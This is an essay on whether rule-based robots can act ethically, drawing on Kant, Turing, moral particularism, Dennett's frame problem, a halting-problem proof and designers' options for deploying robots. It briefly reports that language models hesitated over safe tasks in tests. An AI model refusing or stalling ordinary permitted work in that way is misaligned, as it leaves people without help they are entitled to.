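Immanuel Kant had raised a more basic difficulty. He defined judgement as "the capacity to subsume under rules", meaning the capacity to tell whether something falls under a given rule (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology*). Suppose a designer tries to give a robot this capacity by adding rules. The gate robot's second rule defines a vehicle as a machine that carries people on wheels. The robot then has to tell whether a motorised wheelchair fits that definition, which seems to require a third rule, and so on. *The Art of Judgment* (Makkai, 2021) discusses this as Kant's regress argument.

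Kant concluded that people can practise judgement but cannot learn it from rules. A doctor may know all the rules in the textbook and still misapply them. *Kant's Answer to the Question "What is Stupidity?"* (Pakalski, 2023) explains that Kant called a lack of judgement "stupidity".

In a robot, the regress stops when a classifier labels the camera image "vehicle" or "not a vehicle" without consulting a written definition. Kant thought that examples sharpen people's judgement, and engineers train classifiers on examples. His argument is therefore a serious objection to a robot built entirely from written definitions, but a much weaker one to a robot with a trained classifier. However, the second robot can apply its rules correctly only if the classifier's labels are right, and nobody can check that by reading the rules.

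In 1950 Alan Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. His example was a traffic light that shows red and green at once. A driver may decide it is safest to stop, but that decision may cause a new difficulty later. The example illustrates the claim but doesn't prove it, and Turing wrote only that the task "appears to be impossible".

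Turing made the remark while defending the idea of thinking machines. Some critics argued that people cannot be machines, because machines follow definite rules and people have no complete set of rules. Turing replied that they were confusing *rules of conduct*, which a person can consciously follow, with *laws of behaviour*, which describe what a body does, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A machine must obey laws of behaviour, but it need not contain a complete set of rules of conduct. For example, arithmetic determines a neural network's outputs, but the network contains no list of instructions about what to do.

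Such a machine can be hard to predict. Turing wrote a small program that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to use its earlier replies to predict its reply to an untried number. Similarly, testing a robot in many situations may reveal little about how it will behave in a new one.

### Reasons that depend on context

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known *particularist*, denies that morality depends on principles at all. *Generalists* think principles are the best way to understand morality. Dancy's main argument is *holism* about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a joke. The humour of a remark is often a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive,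 its humour may be no reason at all, and the offence is then a *defeater*. A receptive audience is an *enabler*, which allows the humour to count. A gloomy mood that needs lifting is an *intensifier*, which makes the humour count for more.

The difference between defeating a reason and outweighing it can affect what a robot does. A person lying on the floor is usually a reason to call for help, but not if the person is stretching. A robot that gave "person on the floor" some weight in every case might call an ambulance when someone's pulse rose during stretching.

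Schroeder's *A Matter of Principle* (2007) reviews Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* alongside its main rival, *Principled Ethics* by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge. McKeever and Ridge reply that reasons can depend on context and still follow a pattern. If exercise always cancels the reason to call, a rule can include that exception. They point out that Kant, who based his ethics on a supreme moral principle, arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with that principle.

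Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principle that fit every case would be a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge reply that whether it would be an accident depends on what goodness is. If goodness were just pleasure without malice, a principle with an exception for malicious pleasures would hold because of what goodness is.

McKeever and Ridge also have a positive argument. People with practical wisdom judge well in situations they have never faced, and McKeever and Ridge think this is possible only if a limited number of considerations matter and these affect one another in regular ways. Critics reply that people learn many things reliably without principles, and that even a wise person may fail in completely new circumstances. The second criticism seems right, but it doesn't count against rules for robots in particular, since it implies that anyone can fail in such circumstances.

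Another philosopher, Richard Holton, suggests a milder view that is closer to the claim about robots: each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. If so, a robot with a finite list of rules will sometimes be wrong. But human brains are finite too, so people may sometimes be wrong as well.

A robot with a fixed camera and a fixed amount of memory can also distinguish only a finite number of situations. In principle, a finite table could list the best response to each, although it would be far too large to write. Philosophers on both sides of the debate mostly agree that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so a similar list that paired every complete description with its correct verdict would be true. They don't call such a list a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and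 would explain nothing. A robot could still act well on it, but the people checking the robot could not tell why a verdict was right.

### Specified rules and open-ended exceptions

Henry Richardson suggested in 1990 that people can often resolve a conflict between norms by *specifying* them. They add details about who should do what, when, how and for what purpose, instead of weighing one norm against another. They defend the new version by showing that it fits better with their other commitments. "Protect people in the park" might become "keep moving vehicles off the paths, except when an emergency crew has to reach somebody". Townsend and colleagues did something similar with the care robot's curtain rule.

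This suits robots because it produces a rule with a stated reason that others can criticise. However, two careful groups may specify the same norm differently, and each version may fit its own group's commitments equally well. Someone also has to specify the norm before the robot reaches the gate.

Other philosophers leave the exceptions unspecified. Holton reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one in the circumstances. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say that lying is wrong under normal conditions. Their version allows more kinds of exception, including a game in which bluffing is part of the fun and the usual objection to deceit no longer applies.

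People use such clauses easily, but a robot cannot directly sense whether "that's it" is true. A programmer would normally replace the clause with "none of the listed exceptions applies", as in Dargasz's default rules, and this brings back the problem of the incomplete list. To use Holton's clause as he means it, the robot would have to recognise that nothing else about the situation matters. An open-ended exception therefore makes the rule more accurate by leaving more to situation assessment.

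### A better rule that causes more mistakes

Philosophers distinguish between using a principle as a *standard*, which explains what makes acts right, and as a *guide*, which helps someone decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing, where "buy low and sell high" explains what success is, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful advice. Many consequentialists treat their theory only as a standard, because nobody can work out all the consequences of an act in time.

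A more accurate rule does not always guide a robot better. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles come to the park gate and 20 of them are ambulances on emergency calls. A robot that excludes every vehicle makes 20 mistakes. Its designers then add an exception for ambulances on calls, but the robot misjudges 5 per cent of those ambulances and 5 per cent of the other vehicles. It now shuts out 1 ambulance and admits 49 other vehicles, a total of 50 mistakes.

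In general, suppose an exception applies in a share b of cases and the robot misjudges whether it applies in a share e. If the rule omits the exception, the robot is wrong in a share b of cases. If the rule includes it, the robot is wrong in e × b + e × (1 − b) = e. Adding the exception reduces mistakes only if e is smaller than b, so a rare exception helps only if the robot's perception is very reliable.

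The severity of mistakes matters as well as their number. If shutting out an ambulance is ten times as bad as admitting a van, the simple rule causes 200 units of harm and the refined rule causes 59. In that case, the designers should keep the exception, even though it more than doubles the number of mistakes.

Particularists might say that the robot should judge each vehicle afresh instead of following a rule. One of them, David McNaughton, calls moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance". Brad Hooker, who defends rules, objects that it is hard to trust someone whose conduct is unpredictable. Predictability matters even more for a robot that lives with a patient, who will want to know beforehand what it will report to the doctor.

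Szabo and Modgil describe a compromise in which an agent normally follows rules and works out the consequences directly only when a situation is new. An ambulance driver at the park gate should realise that the ban is mistaken here and drive in. The robot at the gate, like their rescue robot faced with the tracheostomy, would first have to recognise that the rule is mistaken in its situation.

### Three robots and a bomb

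Even with a good rule and good sensors, a robot can fail to use information it already has. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates this with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, needs to retrieve its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has that fact in its memory but does not infer that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

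The designers therefore build R1D1, which works out the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The next robot, R2D1, is supposed to ignore irrelevant side effects. It is sitting outside the room, adding thousands of them to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

This is the *frame problem*. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a system without magic can respond to what is relevant in its context. The name comes from a narrower problem in early AI programs, which used logic to deduce the results of actions and needed "frame axioms" to state what each action leaves unchanged, for example that a blue block is still blue after a robot moves it. With 100 properties and 50 kinds of action, a programmer might need 5,000 such statements.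 Programmers could instead have the program assume that an action changes only what its description says it changes. But then a robot that carries a plate of turkey to the table will conclude that the turkey is still in the kitchen, which is R1's mistake.

More knowledge would not solve the problem. Dennett imagines giving R1D1 the exact probability of every effect of its plan, including a 0.7864 probability that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot still has to find the last of these before the bomb explodes.

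Most of the robots in the earlier cases avoid the frame problem because their designers decided in advance which facts matter. Dennett thought that programs that also relied on stereotyped situations did well while the world matched the stereotype, but otherwise behaved like insects, repeating a fixed routine that no longer made sense. The gate robot could make R1's mistake by opening the gate for an ambulance and letting a toddler who had been leaning on it wander into the road.

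### How far the problem applies to learned systems

Training adjusts how strongly each part of the input affects a neural network's output, so a network that has learned to recognise danger gives little weight to the colour of the walls. It does this without listing side effects and discarding the irrelevant ones, and it can do it in a fixed amount of time. The form of the problem that R1D1 and R2D1 faced, in which the robot runs out of time sorting through trivia, has therefore largely gone, although a model that reasons at length before it answers could bring back a milder version.

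A robot can still fail as R1 did, by overlooking something important. Language models can often pick out what matters in a picture, but even the best make mistakes. In Cui and colleagues' tests, they hesitated over safe tasks, which suggests that they gave weight to things that did not matter. Training teaches a network what was relevant in its examples, but something else may be relevant in an unusual situation.

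People make such mistakes too. Dennett points out that they overlook obvious obstacles when planning how to move a piano, and that they cope partly by checking their progress as they go. Winfield's guard robots also checked frequently, but they compared only positions and collisions. A robot that checked more broadly would need a way to determine what to look for.

Hicks (2014), in *Virtue Ethics for Robots*, argues that robots may also fail to think of the right option. In one example, an armed robot finds enemy soldiers barricaded in a building with a dozen children. Its only options seem to be attacking or letting the soldiers escape, but it might drive everyone out with smoke or call for support. Hicks thinks finding such alternatives takes creativity on the spot, which principles for ranking known options cannot supply. This objection is weaker now that language models can generate options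 nobody listed, but the robot would still have to judge whether smoke was safe for the children.

Hicks also believes that some situations have no right answer. If a child runs in front of a self-driving car that can only hit the child or endanger its passenger, both choices may be seriously wrong. It would then be unfair to blame the rule for not giving a right answer.

### A question that no program can always answer

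Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, tried to prove that some situations have a right answer that no computer can reliably find. In their example, an engineer with a criminal past has written the control software for a railway junction. The software may contain a hidden instruction that sends a train onto a track where people are working. She hands over the complete source code. A robot must release her if the software is safe and keep her in custody if it is malicious.

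The rule is clear and the robot has all the information, but no program can make this decision correctly for every possible piece of software. The proof uses the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a program will stop or run for ever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that did the opposite of whatever the first predicted the second would do.

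Applied to the junction, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program B whose halting is in question.
2. Write junction software that runs B for n steps whenever it receives a signal n digits long.
3. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise it sends the train along the safe track.
4. Some signal will therefore cause a crash if B eventually stops, and no signal will if B runs for ever.
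5. A robot that could always tell safe software from malicious software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The software in this construction always finishes quickly, so a promise from the engineer that it never gets stuck would not help the robot.

The proof correctly rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but it leaves open whether a checker could be right about all the software that real junctions use. Englert and colleagues accept that the problem cases may be rare, and they do not say whether a human inspector could do better.

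The proof also depends on signals of unlimited length. If the software starts afresh for each signal and accepts at most 40 binary digits, there are about 2.2 trillion possible signals. A computer testing a million a second would finish in about 25 days. With a limit of 80 digits, it would take about 77 billion years, but the problem would still be decidable in principle.

Instead of trusting the engineer or locking her up, the robot could also refuse to install any software that comes without a computer-checkable proof of safety. It could enforce this rule because a program can always check a finished proof. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend requiring such proofs for intelligent machines. An honest engineer who could not supply one would lose the contract, but the robot would not lock her up.

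The example from Englert and colleagues is purely a failure of situation assessment, since the rule is good and the information is complete. But its condition concerns what a program would do with every possible input, which is very different from a condition like "a person is on the floor". The result gives little support to the ban on autonomous weapons that they use it to argue for, since virus scanners face the same limit and are still useful. They also worry that a government could excuse its robots' crimes as mathematically unavoidable, but this would be a bad excuse because the theorem does not show that any particular killing was unavoidable.

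### Keeping robots away from moral decisions

None of these arguments proves that a robot must do badly at a particular job, but designers still have to decide what to do about its likely mistakes. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, argues that the responsible choice is to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. She reviewed systems such as the Andersons' reminder robot, Arkin's governor and Winfield's guards, and found that each worked only in a narrow setting. She thinks many of them deal with safety rather than ethics. She says a situation calls for moral competence when it is ambiguous, has no single correct answer and requires an understanding of the people involved. Deciding when to praise or restrain a child is one example, unlike stopping a robot from falling into a hole.

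Sharkey also doubts that machines without living bodies could develop a sense of morality, since they feel no pain and cannot care about anyone. A patient might reply that it matters more whether the robot does the right thing. Some of her doubts about whether machines can interpret social situations predate today's language models. Her argument that people remain responsible for the robots they deploy, whatever the robots can do, is more convincing.

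Her proposal is hard to carry out because ordinary jobs turn into moral ones without warning. A medication reminder, for example, is a simple safety device until the patient refuses the pill. Keeping robots out may also leave some people without help, such as an old man who falls at home at three in the morning with nobody else there.

### Limits on place and help from people

A less drastic approach is to restrict where and when a robot works. This is most reliable when the robot can check the limits with a map or a clock, for example if it may only carry linen along one hospital corridor at night. But designers cannot control everything that happens inside those limits. If a visitor collapses in the corridor, the robot faces a situation that the restriction was supposed to exclude.

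Designers can also have the robot pass hard cases to a person. Remote helpers can make mistakes, as one did in Austin, but a more basic problem is that the robot must first recognise which cases are hard. Suppose that 1 situation in 1,000 is hard, and that the robot refers 90 per cent of the hard ones and 5 per cent of the easy ones. In a million situations, it refers 900 hard cases and 49,950 easy ones, and handles the other 100 hard cases itself. Fewer than 1 in 50 referrals are hard, so the helpers may stop paying attention.

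### Accepting a robot that beats the average human

Arkin would accept a robot that makes mistakes if it makes fewer than the humans it replaces. This standard is sensible when everyone faces a similar risk, but a lower average error rate can still leave some people worse off. Suppose human carers in a home with 100 residents miss 1 fall in 10, and are equally likely to overlook any resident. A robot detects every fall except those of 5 residents, whose wheelchairs prevent it from recognising a fall. If all the residents fall equally often, the robot halves the number of missed falls, but the chance that a fall by one of those 5 residents is noticed drops from 90 per cent to zero.
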